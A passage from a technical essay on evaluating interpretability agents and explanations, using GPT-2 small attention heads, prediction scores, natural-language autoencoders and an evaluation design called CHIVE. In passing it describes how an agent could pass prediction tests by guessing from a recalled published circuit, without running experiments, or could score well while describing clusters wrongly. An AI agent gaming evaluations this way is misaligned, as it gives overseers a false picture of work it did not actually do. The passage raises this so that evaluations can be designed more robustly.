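This is zero if the heads attend to the same tokens, even if their outputs have opposite effects. Heads 10.0 and 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which have opposite effects on the recipient's name, could look interchangeable if their attention patterns are similar enough. Haklay and colleagues found that the other name movers were closer to 10.0 than heads from other groups were. The problem may therefore be small in this circuit, but an evaluator should check such pairs directly. Replacing one head's weights with a copy of the other's, instead of exchanging them, would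 show the difference.

Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads. It scores the agent's grouping but not its descriptions, so an agent could describe every cluster wrongly and get the same score.

### Right predictions from a wrong explanation

Prediction scores measure how well an explanation fits the target model, regardless of where the explanation came from. Suppose an agent guesses that head 9.9 copies the recipient's name. From that guess it can predict where the head attends, what the head writes, and what happens when someone disables it, so the agent would pass all three tests without running an experiment. To find out whether the agent used evidence, an evaluator still has to change the evidence and see whether the explanation changes.

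An explanation can also predict the target model's behaviour well and still be wrong. The two programs described earlier for comparing the numbers of "x" and "y" tokens always give the same answer, so an explanation that names the wrong program would predict every output correctly. Natural-language autoencoders raise a similar problem. One model turns an activation into a description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to recreate the activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does.

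The evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing predictions on which plausible explanations disagree. For example, the guess that head 10.7 copies the recipient's name is wrong, but it correctly predicts the head's attention and is consistent with the model's usual answer. The evaluator can expose the error by asking what disabling the head will do, because the guess implies that the name's probability will fall, when in fact it rises.

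CHIVE's design would work for such questions. The evaluator would disable or patch components in ways the agent hadn't tried, then ask a predictor what would happen, once with the agent's explanation and once with only the task and each component's type and position. The predictor shouldn't see the head numbers, or it might recall the published circuit. Each intervention could rule out only explanations that predict a result other than the one observed, so the evaluator would need to know which rival explanations are plausible before choosing what to test.
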